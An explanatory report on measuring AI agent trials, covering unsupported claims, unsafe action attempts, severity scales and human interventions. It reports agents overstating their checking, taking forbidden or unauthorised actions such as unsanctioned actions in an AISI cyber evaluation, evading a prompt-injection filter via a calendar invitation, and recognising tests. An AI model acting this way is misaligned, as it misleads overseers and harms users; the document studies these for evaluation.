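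The claim check should cover passed runs as well as failed ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) defines a "false success claim" as a case where the agent saw a good sign, such as a passing test, and declared the task done, but the benchmark's verifier gave it zero. This definition is useful for explaining failures, but it leaves out an agent that gets the right answer and lies about how thoroughly it checked.

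### Strictness and completeness

An agent can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. For example, "Some invoices may need attention" is almost impossible to fault but gives the manager no useful information. A team that chooses configurations only because they produce few unsupported claims will tend to get agents that write this vaguely.

Published scores have the same weakness. FActScore leaves out the cases where a system declines to answer, which ChatGPT did for 14.2% of the people it was asked about. In the study by Onweller and colleagues, 51.4% of Pixtral Large's citations passed the support check, compared with 47.7% of GPT-5.4's. But Pixtral Large produced a report with valid citations for only one question in six, while GPT-5.4 did so for every question.

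F1@K is the usual way to take completeness into account. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with SAFE, a method that checks claims through web searches, and *VERISCORE* (2024) adopted it. If a text has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. The score is 0 if no claim has support.

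Suppose K is 20. The report with nine supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45, so its F1@K is 0.60. The report with 37 out of 40 has a precision of 0.925 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 0.96. The shorter report scores much lower because it has fewer than 20 supported claims. If K were 9, it would score 0.95, almost the same as the longer one.

The score therefore depends heavily on K, which *VERISCORE* sets to the median number of claims in the models' own outputs. If all the models write long outputs, K rises and a concise report is scored as incomplete. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle for this reason. F1@K also counts any supported claim toward recall, even a pointless one, so adding 30 easily supported claims to the shorter report would raise its score from 0.60 to 0.99.

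Completeness is better defined by what the reader needs. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) covers tasks in which the text must include a given set of claims, and sets K to the number of claims in that set. Jafari and colleagues build a list of reference facts from retrieved sources and measure how many the text covers, optionally giving important facts more weight. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44.4% of the facts and GPT-4o mini covered 42.6%, but Gemini made over 50% more claims and its precision was ten points lower.

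In an agent trial, the rubric already lists most of the facts the reader needs. The team can therefore report the share of required facts that the agent stated and, as a separate figure, the number of material unsupported claims. Suppose the agent opened 31 of the 40 invoices and found three mismatches. The manager needs four facts from the agent's closing message: the three mismatches and the number of invoices it checked.

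| Closing message | Material unsupported claims | Required facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| Names the three mismatches and claims to have checked all forty invoices | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Names the three mismatches and reports that nine invoices remain unchecked | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Warns that some invoices may need attention | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Yang and colleagues propose a similar test for evaluators, using an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report on the same work. The three reports should get the same task score and differ only in their reporting score. A team can write a few such sets by hand and run its checker on them before the trial.

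The checker also needs a rule for hedged claims. "This invoice appears to be a duplicate" is supported if the trajectory shows two invoices with the same number and amount, but not if the agent never compared them. A general warning that the email may contain errors should not excuse any particular claim, because an agent could add that warning to every email and never have a claim counted as unsupported.

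The two figures also show what has changed between versions. If a new prompt cuts material unsupported claims from 0.6 to 0.2 per task and the agent still states 92% of the required facts, it has become more careful. If that share drops to 70%, the agent may have improved at least partly by saying less, and the manager will have to look up the missing facts herself.

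## How are unsafe action attempts counted?

The agent's finished work didn't show that it had tried to pay an overdue invoice, which it was forbidden to do. To count such attempts, a team has to decide which actions are unsafe, where to look for attempts, and how to turn the count into a rate.

Whether an action is unsafe depends first on whether someone with the right to request it has done so. Paying the invoice would be fine if the manager had asked for it. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a fired employee asks the agent to make a company's private code repository public, and several models did it. The plan should therefore state what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

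An authorised action can still be unsafe if it causes harm that a careful person would have avoided. In another task, an agent with permission to edit a program wrote a secret access key into the code, where any reader could copy it.

A workable rule for actions that the instructions don't mention is that the agent may take them without asking if they affect only the user's own files and are easy to undo. Under this rule, making a spare copy of the bank statement is safe, but deleting the original is not.

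An attempt starts when the agent calls a tool. If the agent considers paying the invoice in its reasoning but decides against it, that isn't an attempt. Asking the manager for permission isn't an unsafe attempt either, although her answer counts as an intervention.

### Why blocked attempts count

The number of harmful actions an agent completes depends on its environment as well as its choices. An agent that attempts a forbidden payment in one run out of ten will look safe if the payment service is down during the trial, but its payments will go through after release, when the service is working.

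*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts only actions that visibly changed the environment. This is a reasonable measure of damage, but a team also needs to know what the agent tried to do. Recording blocked and completed attempts separately shows how the agent behaves and how well the harness contains it.

Removing a tool can lower the count of unsafe attempts without making the agent more careful. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested agents on office tasks after planting an attacker's instructions in the material they read. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini carried out a harmful action in 27 of 55 runs. With a filter that removed dangerous tools, it did so in one run, and the other 54 contained no blocked attempts, probably because the model no longer had those tools to call.

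In the one remaining run, the agent passed on the attacker's message through a calendar invitation. The benchmark's check looked for an email, so it reported that the filter had stopped every attack.

For the invoice trial, it is better to keep the payment tool and connect it to a dummy service that records and rejects every request. If the released agent will have no payment tool, the trial should leave it out too, but then the trial won't measure how the agent would behave with one.

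### Checking the final state and the trajectory

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran seven models on 356 workplace tasks. The agents had a real browser, file system and terminal, and could chat with simulated colleagues. A program checked the final state for specific damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 also read each trajectory and judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely, even if it had not succeeded.

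The table gives the share of tasks with unsafe behaviour for four of the models. It covers only tasks in which, according to GPT-4.1, the agent reached the hazard. The last column includes both the cases found by trajectory review and those found only by the state check.

| Model | State check | Trajectory review | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 53% | 66% |
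| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 63% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 32% | 73% | 79% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and the state check often flagged different tasks, even though their overall results seem to agree. Each missed about 15% of tasks that the other marked unsafe. GPT-4.1 tended to miss small details in tasks about passwords and other credentials, while the state check missed failed attempts and harmful text.

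The choice of method can also reverse a model's ranking. Of the seven models, o3-mini narrowly had the lowest unsafe rate by state check but had the highest by trajectory review.

Even the combined figures may be too low. Two experts labelled 72% of a random sample of GPT-4o's trajectories unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labelled only 36% unsafe. GPT-4.1 often treated a tool error as evidence that the agent had never reached the hazard. It also missed cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request without saying that it agreed. A newer model would probably do better, but the team should check its labels against human labels, as with any grader.

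A final-state check can also miss harm that the agent later undoes. For example, an invoice agent could make the bank statement public for an hour and then hide it again. Li and colleagues tested models as planners for simulated robots, with some safety conditions applying during the task and others at the end. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct met 74% of the conditions at the end but only 9% of those during the task. GPT-5 met 45% of the conditions at the end and 49% of those during the task, so a check of the final state alone would have made Qwen look much safer than GPT-5.

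A program can check many rules by searching the trajectory for unsafe attempts. If the agent may not make payments, every call to the payment service counts as one, whatever the agent intended. As the calendar invitation shows, the program should look for effects as well as particular tools, so a rule against sending data outside the company should cover emails, invitations and shared files. The model reviewer can then handle the questions that need judgment, such as whether an email reveals something private.

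### Actions or runs

After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported both the number of unsanctioned actions and the number of runs in which they occurred. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
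|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate over all runs was 8.2%, but no single model was close to that. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of runs with an unsafe action attempt is usually better for comparing configurations, because actions within a run are often connected. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained line of activity, so treating them as 19 independent events would exaggerate the evidence. Even the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

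The number of unsafe actions is still worth reporting because it shows persistence. An agent that gives up after one rejected payment is less worrying than one that tries four other ways to send the money. The team also needs a rule for retries. If a payment request times out and the agent sends it five more times, that counts as one action with six calls. Unsafe actions shouldn't be divided by all tool calls, because opening a few extra files would lower the agent's rate.

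The AISI test conditions were unusual. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the permitted networks and several systems that were out of bounds. But it did not specifically tell the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in other ways. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so neither 8.2% nor 21% is an estimate for ordinary use.

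### When success and safety come apart

Separate success and safety rates don't show how often an agent finishes its work by doing something unsafe. To measure that, the team has to sort runs into four groups, according to whether the agent completed the task and whether it acted safely. Li and colleagues did this for 13 agents on 1,312 tasks involving websites, phone apps and simulated robots. Each task contained a hazard, but no user or third party was trying to cause harm. The table shows two of the robot planners.

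| Share of tasks | GPT-5 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 24.8% | 6.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 41.0% | 7.5% |
| Failed safely | 5.6% | 24.2% |
| Failed unsafely | 28.6% | 62.1% |

Both models behaved safely in 30.4% of tasks, although GPT-5 completed nearly five times as many tasks as the other model. GPT-5 completed 41.0% of all tasks unsafely, the highest rate among the 13 agents. This was 62% of the tasks it completed. Unsafe completion should be much less common in ordinary work, because most of it contains no planted hazard.

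The everyday tasks in *ShellBench* show a smaller gap. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, compared with about 21% of the other runs. Correct runs were safer on average, but still far from reliably safe. On one task about freight charges, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

A high pass rate didn't guarantee safety. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate of the twelve models, but 13.8% of its otherwise correct runs failed a safety criterion, compared with 6.5% to 7.1% for the three models with higher pass rates.

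Some of these failures are omissions rather than unsafe actions. Koc and colleagues point out that an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in their public-release tasks just by not mentioning something. The most-failed criterion required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and 422 of 531 runs failed it. Leaving out the pickup could cause harm, but the criterion partly measures whether the answer is complete.

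On most tasks, the grader judges the finished files, so a blocked attempt that left no trace in them wouldn't count. The 9.9% could also be too high or too low, because people who checked the grader's work found both false fails and false passes on safety criteria.

An agent trial should count only things the agent did as unsafe action attempts, and report omissions with the rubric results. For example, an email that recommends paying an invoice twice belongs in the unsafe count. An email that merely fails to warn about the duplicate invoice is incomplete, and should be scored that way even if the rubric's writer called the warning a safety criterion.

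### Grading severity

Suppose configurations A and B each take four unsafe actions in 100 runs. All of A's are unauthorised draft payments that the manager can delete. Three of B's are also drafts, but the fourth gives a supplier permanent access to the company's bank statements. The counts are equal, but B has done far more harm.

In July 2026, Owiredu-Ashley proposed a scale that grades a run by the worst action the agent took. The grade depends on whether that action is reversible, whether it affects anyone else, and whether it gives someone new access or powers. The examples here are from the invoice task.

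| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | The agent only reconciles the invoices |
| 1 | A control blocks the attempt | The payment service rejects a forbidden payment |
| 2 | Reversible, affects only the user | The agent saves an unauthorised draft payment |
| 3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | The agent deletes the only copy of the statement |
| 4 | Affects another party or shared data | The agent emails the statement to an outsider |
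| 5 | Expands access or powers | The agent gives an outsider access to the folder |
| 6 | A chain of increasingly severe actions | The agent emails the statement, then gives access |

On this scale, A has four actions at level 2, while B has three at level 2 and one at level 5. The team should report the number of actions at each level. Averages of 2 and 2.75 would make the difference look small, and averaging treats the steps between levels as equal. With counts by level, the team can also make the release gate stricter for serious actions.

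Grading by severity changed the study's assessment of spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with 50 runs in each group.

| Worst level reached | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

The benchmark's attack success rate fell from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. Four runs that severe are too few to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the remaining attacks became more dangerous. If they were divided at random between two groups of 50, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen about 62% of the time. The fall in the success rate could easily be due to chance too.

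Level 1 gives every blocked action the same grade, whether the agent tried to save a draft or to send every customer's bank details to a stranger. This is a weakness when counting attempts, so a team should grade each attempt by what would have happened if it had succeeded, and record separately whether anything blocked it.

Level 6 also needs a clearer definition. One of the paper's examples is sending data to an outsider and then deleting the sent email. By the scale's own definitions, the severity falls from level 4 for the first action to level 3 for the second. All three language models that graded the runs gave the level 6 cases a 4, which may be due as much to the definition as to the graders. Otherwise they did well, matching the program's grades in 86% to 97% of 188 runs.

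The study counts only actions that help an attacker, so it leaves out the agent's own mistakes. Researchers running a trial with no attacker can apply the same levels to their own list of unsafe actions.

### Agents that fail before the dangerous step

An agent that crashes before it opens the overdue invoice never has the chance to pay it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that between 35% and 49% of tasks ended before the agent reached the hazard, often because it couldn't log in or find its way around a website. The choice of denominator changes which of these two models looks safer:

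| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that reached the hazard | 65.2% | 51.1% |
| Unsafe, as a share of those tasks | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| Unsafe, as a share of all tasks | 34.3% | 32.1% |

Over all tasks, DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer. But once it reached the hazard, it behaved unsafely more often than GPT-5 did.

The remedy is to count opportunities, meaning runs in which the agent reached a point where it could take the unsafe action. The rate per opportunity measures how often the agent attempts the action when it can. The rate over all runs measures how often the company would see an attempt from the agent in its present state. A team needs both, because a software update that fixes the login problem could sharply increase the rate over all runs without changing the rate per opportunity.

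An opportunity for an unsafe action should be identified by an event in the log wherever possible, such as opening the overdue invoice. If a model has to judge whether a run reached the hazard, it can get the denominator wrong. In the sample that experts checked, GPT-4.1 marked 42% of the runs as ending before the hazard, while the experts marked 21%.

Counting opportunities doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because a stronger agent may reach hazards in harder tasks. The team can also compare the two configurations only on tasks where both reached the hazard, or start some runs just before the hazard, with the earlier steps already done.

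*ShellBench* has the opposite bias, because a run that leaves no files can fail its safety criteria. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of all its runs but in 15.8% of those that left files. A crash can therefore look safe in one trial and unsafe in another. Both trials should count it as a failed task and record an opportunity for unsafe action only if the agent reached the hazard before crashing.

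### Refusals and harmless twins

An agent that refuses every task never attempts a forbidden payment. To detect such blanket refusal, the team can pair each hazardous task with a nearly identical harmless one in which the same action is allowed. For example, if the hazardous task forbids payments, the harmless one can ask the agent to pay the overdue invoice from an approved account.

Suppose the team runs 50 such pairs. Configuration A attempts a forbidden payment in 2 of the hazardous tasks and correctly makes 46 of the 50 permitted payments. Configuration B attempts no forbidden payments but makes only 9 of the permitted ones. B probably avoids forbidden payments because it rarely makes any payment. An agent that made no forbidden payments and 46 permitted ones would have shown that it can distinguish the two situations.

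The unsafe and harmless versions of a task should differ only in what makes the action unsafe. If the harmless version is also shorter or has tidier files, those differences could explain a difference in results.

Tests with openly malicious users are a poor guide to how safely an agent handles ordinary work. In OpenAgentSafety, Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks with a malicious user, but in 86% of the tasks where the user meant no harm and no simulated colleague was involved.

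### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. It might act more carefully because someone is likely to check its work, or less carefully because its actions are unlikely to hurt anyone. The trial could therefore make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it will be in use.

In an analysis of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. There was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. So the belief that it was in a simulation may not explain its actions. This evidence comes from one model in an unusual setting,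 so it would be rash to apply it to an invoice agent. AISI reports mixed evidence about what the agents in its own incident believed.

The first remedy is to make the test look like real work. Suppliers should have plausible names, old files should be a little untidy, and hazards should appear among ordinary tasks instead of in a separate safety set. A reviewer can also search the trajectories for the agent's remarks about being in a test and report how common they are.

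The team can also run the same tasks in two versions, one with an obvious sign that it is a test and one without. If the agent attempts forbidden payments in 1 of 100 runs with the sign and 9 of 100 without it, the lower figure is a poor guide to real use. Equal rates are less informative, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests without mentioning it. The team should therefore limit the agent's permissions when it is first released and keep counting attempts in the real logs.

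### No unsafe attempts in 300 runs

A trial with no unsafe attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If an agent makes an unsafe attempt in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5%. A rate of 1% is therefore just about compatible with a perfect result, by the usual 95% standard. At 2%, the chance of seeing none drops to 0.2%, so the team can rule that out with some confidence.

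The rule of three approximates this 95% upper limit on the true rate as 3/n after n independent runs with no events. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small rate p, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n. The limit is about 10% after 30 such runs, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. If the company runs the invoice agent 2,000 times a month, a 1% rate would mean about 20 forbidden attempts a month.

The runs have to be independent and similar to the agent's real work. Thirty repeats of ten tasks also make 300 runs, but they show little about hazards those ten tasks don't contain. If the agent reached the overdue invoice in only 60 of the 300 runs, it had only 60 opportunities, so the upper limit on its rate of unsafe attempts per opportunity is 3/60, or 5%.

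The rule also assumes that the team notices every attempt. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the upper limit after 300 clean runs is about 2%, because the true rate could be twice the rate the reviewer detects. Before relying on a count of zero, the team can insert a few trajectories with known unsafe attempts and check that the reviewer finds them.

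## How are human interventions counted?

A single total of human interventions gives equal weight to correcting a due date after the agent has processed invoices, approving an email with a click, and stopping the agent while it sends bank details to a stranger. A team should therefore sort interventions by type before counting them.

| Kind | Example from the invoice task | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
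| Routine approval | The manager clicks "yes" before the agent emails its summary | The harness requires approval |
| Answer to a question | She tells the agent which of two accounts to use | The agent lacked information or didn't look for it |
| Correction | She points out that it has opened last month's statement | The agent made a mistake but could continue |
| Takeover | She does the rest of the matching herself | The agent was stuck, or she lost patience |
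| Emergency stop | She cuts off its access to email | The agent was about to cause harm |
| Repair after delivery | She fixes a due date in the finished work | Nobody caught the error during the run |

The team should also record who started each intervention. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts human input into clarification of the task, feedback on the work and control over actions, and either the agent or the person can start any of these. A question from the agent may show good judgment, while an interruption from the person often means that the agent has already gone wrong. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, one user asked an agent to update a README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

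An intervention is needed if the run would otherwise have failed, broken a rule or produced work the user would reject. People often step in without such a reason. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people watched a student work through brain teasers and could send help. On questions the student would have solved alone, the watchers stepped in 37% of the time, and 40% when they had full information. Only six of the 30 questions were of this kind, so the rates are rough. An agent can also cause needless interventions, such as by asking the manager for a figure that is on the bank statement.

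A needed intervention isn't always the agent's fault. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* that people stepped in to correct errors, to get past web pages the agent couldn't handle, and to add preferences they had left out. Some users who asked for toothpaste thought to name the brand they wanted only when they saw the agent choosing another. Recording the cause of each intervention keeps evaluators from blaming the agent for vague instructions.

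### Assisted and unassisted success

Suppose configurations A and B each attempt 100 tasks while a supervisor watches and corrects them.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without correction | 40 | 55 |
| Completed after correction | 30 | 5 |
| All completed tasks | 70 | 60 |
| Failed | 30 | 40 |

Agent A has the higher total success, 70 to 60, but agent B has the higher unassisted success, 55 to 40. A company that will always have someone watching may prefer A. B is probably the better choice for a company whose agent will work overnight with nobody there. If a trial reported only total success, A would look better to both companies.

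The plan has to define "unassisted". A success can still count as unassisted after an approval that changes nothing, but a correction or a repair makes it assisted. If the manager takes over and finishes the work, the run should count as a failure. Answers to questions are harder to classify. Asking the manager which account to use is part of doing the task well if only she knows, but her reply is assistance if the agent could have found the answer in the files.

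A completed 40 tasks without correction, and it might also have completed some of the 30 corrected tasks alone. Its success rate without a supervisor could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 70%, assuming that supervision did not change the outcome of any other run. The only way to find out is to run the same tasks without a supervisor.

Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in six fields, including airline bookings and coding. They gave the human side five levels of authority, from none to full control. When agent and human worked as equal partners, they completed up to 65.4% of the tasks the agent had failed alone. In one airline task, the agent alone left a customer in business class instead of economy and changed the booking without permission. It succeeded both with an equal partner and when the human led, but the human-led exchange took 50% more turns. The human side followed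 preset personas, so a real customer might give less useful answers.

Human help can also improve one measure and worsen another. Somerstep and colleagues found that in workplace tasks, a simulated user helped the agent complete more of the workflow, but the agent's tool calls became less accurate and its claims less well supported. The collaborative tasks also withheld information that the agent had to ask for, which may explain part of the decline. A team should therefore also report unsupported claims and unsafe action attempts separately for assisted and unassisted runs.

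### Human minutes per accepted deliverable

Human minutes per accepted deliverable measures how much work the agent leaves for people, which success rates don't show. It is the total time people spend on a set of tasks until every task has an acceptable result, divided by the number of those results. That time includes watching the agent, answering questions, making corrections, reviewing the output and redoing failures by hand.

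Suppose that each run of the two configurations above needs 2 minutes of supervision and 4 minutes of review. Each correction takes 6 minutes, and redoing a failed task takes 30. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the supervisor makes corrections only in runs that succeed.

| Human minutes for 100 tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 200 | 200 |
| Corrections | 180 | 30 |
| Review | 400 | 400 |
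| Redoing failures | 900 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,680 | 1,830 |
| Per accepted deliverable | 16.8 | 18.3 |

Both configurations save time compared with doing each task by hand, which takes 30 minutes. A saves more than B, even though it needs six times as many corrections. It needs 25 more corrections but leaves 10 fewer failures to redo by hand, which saves 300 minutes. A therefore saves more time as long as each correction takes less than 12 minutes.

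Supervision saves time overall for A but not for B. If nobody watched, and every corrected run failed instead, A's figure would rise to 22.0 minutes and B's would fall to 17.5. Watching and correcting B takes 230 minutes and saves only 150 minutes of redone work. The company might still want someone to watch B, because a supervisor can also stop a forbidden payment.

Leaving out the failures would reverse the ranking. A's remaining human work is 780 minutes for 70 completed tasks, or 11.1 minutes each, and B's is 630 minutes for 60, or 10.5 each. Someone still has to reconcile the invoices an agent fails on, but this version ignores that work, so it favors an agent that fails without taking up much human time.

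When measuring human time, a team should log the minutes people spend watching the agent as well as the minutes they spend acting. If one person supervises several runs at once, the watching time should be divided among them. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 20 people worked with a web agent on 20 tasks each. On the ten standard tasks, people's own steps took an average of 23.9 seconds out of 117.0, but anyone who watched the agent throughout spent much more time than that.

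Minutes also don't measure how demanding the work is. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by mental effort, from monitoring and deciding when to let the system resume, up to work that needs detailed planning. Ten minutes repairing a reconciliation can be more tiring than ten minutes of approvals, so it helps to report the time for each kind of intervention alongside the total.

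### Interventions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, is probably the largest study of how people supervise agents. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. It also recorded whether users let the agent act without asking them to approve each step. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

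New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Whether experienced users appear to supervise less or more therefore depends on whether a team counts approvals or interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble.

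On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone, which doesn't suggest a fault in the agent.

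These figures come from one company's products, and Claude itself classified the reasons. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand. The default settings at the time required approval for each action, which pushed new users toward approving instead of interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and software is easier to test than most office work. The study describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, so it doesn't show how often an invoice agent would need help.

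OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers longer tasks by the company's own researchers. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure counts a task with one intervention the same as a task with twenty. It also doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded without help, although OpenAI concludes that its agents still need significant steering.

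In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks, and people had resolved 76.0% of these difficulties. In 35.2% of the 588 tasks, they added context or clarified the requirements, and in 34.7% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method. They took over in only 0.7%. Because participants recalled only the most serious difficulty in each task, these figures probably leave out many small approvals and fixes. Still, they suggest that a trial that doesn't record advice would miss most of the help that agents receive.

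### When fewer interventions are bad news

A low count may mean the supervisor wasn't paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people notice a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

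Anthropic published this study to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, a supervisor who approves nearly everything will produce the same low intervention count for a careful agent and a reckless one.

A low count can also mean that the agent should have asked for help but didn't. If an invoice agent guesses which of two accounts to use, nobody intervenes during the run, but a wrong guess may need a long repair a week later. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested this trade-off by varying how many times an agent could fail before it asked a person. On a difficult crafting task, raising the limit from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%, but success dropped sharply when the limit went above three. On an easier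 task, the agent succeeded every time with limits up to five.

People sometimes can't intervene even when they want to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes users who can't see what an agent is doing, who get control back only after it has acted, or who try to stop it and fail. The count should therefore include failed or late attempts to stop the agent.

A drop in interventions is better evidence of progress if success rises at the same time. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled over the same period, although Claude judged the success of these sessions too.

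### Self-driving cars in California

California has tried using interventions as a public measure of a technology. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its roads have had to report each "disengagement". VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* defines this as the self-driving mode switching off because the technology has failed or because the test driver has to take control for safety. The companies also report their mileage. They questioned the value of these figures, though Claims Journal (2020) noted that no other standardised measure existed.

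The rate depends on where a company tests. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, a critique by the law firm Fenwick, argues that the reports reward testing in easy conditions and that vague wording makes them misleading. Similarly, a team could halve the number of human interventions by giving its agent only invoices that match.

The reports may also have discouraged drivers from stepping in. The blog post *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), signed "brad", argues that the reports push companies toward unsafe choices. A test driver who knows that each takeover will count against the company has a reason to wait a little longer, as does a manager who wants a new agent to do well in its trial.

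A company could also report few disengagements and still have many crashes. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that Cruise, a self-driving car company, reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October 2017. Cruise attributed its many crashes partly to testing almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is complex.

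California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it never designed disengagement reports for comparing companies. Its new rules, announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies that would have to file the reports had argued for the change, so it isn't purely a technical judgment. Companies still have to report a takeover if the driver was responding to a system failure that kept the car from driving reliably. This is a good reason for agent trials to record why each intervention happened.

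### A protocol for counting

The number of interventions depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. Guo and colleagues found four styles of intervention among people using the same web agent. Some rarely stepped in, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. If a hands-on person supervises configuration A and a hands-off person supervises configuration B, the trial will partly compare the two people.

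Written rules reduce this problem. For the invoice task, they might require the supervisor to step in if the agent is about to break a rule, has opened the wrong file, or has tried the same failed action three times. They should also require the supervisor to leave the agent alone if it is merely using a different method. A prepared answer sheet ensures that the agent gets the same information in both configurations when it asks the same question. The rules also have to cover approvals, because a harness that requires approval before every email will produce more approvals than one that requires it only before payments.

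Each supervisor should handle both configurations, in random order and on different tasks, without knowing which is which. Hiding the configuration may be impossible if their screens or approval prompts differ. Even then, the random order keeps one supervisor's habits from affecting only one configuration.

The team also has to decide how to count help that continues over several steps. Guo and colleagues use two measures. Frequency is the number of separate interventions divided by the total number of steps, and intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. If the manager takes four steps in a row during a 20-step run, the frequency is 1/20, or 5%, and the intensity is 4/16, or 25%. If she takes the four steps at separate points, the intensity is still 25%, but the frequency is 20% because she has to interrupt her own work four times instead of once.

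After the trial, reviewers should look for cases where the supervisor should have intervened but didn't, and cases where the supervisor intervened needlessly. They could use the same method as the evaluation of *Sentry* (2026), a system that steps in automatically when an agent fails. Reviewers in that evaluation examined 200 short sections of trajectories and judged whether each needed an intervention because of an invalid action, repeated steps without progress, poor grounding or a similar failure. The system's decisions were right for 86.0% of the sections, so an automatic detector could help to find cases but shouldn't replace the reviewers.

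Reviewers in an agent trial should see each trajectory only up to the point they are judging. If they know that the run later failed, they will find it too easy to conclude that someone should have stepped in. They also shouldn't see what the supervisor did at that point.

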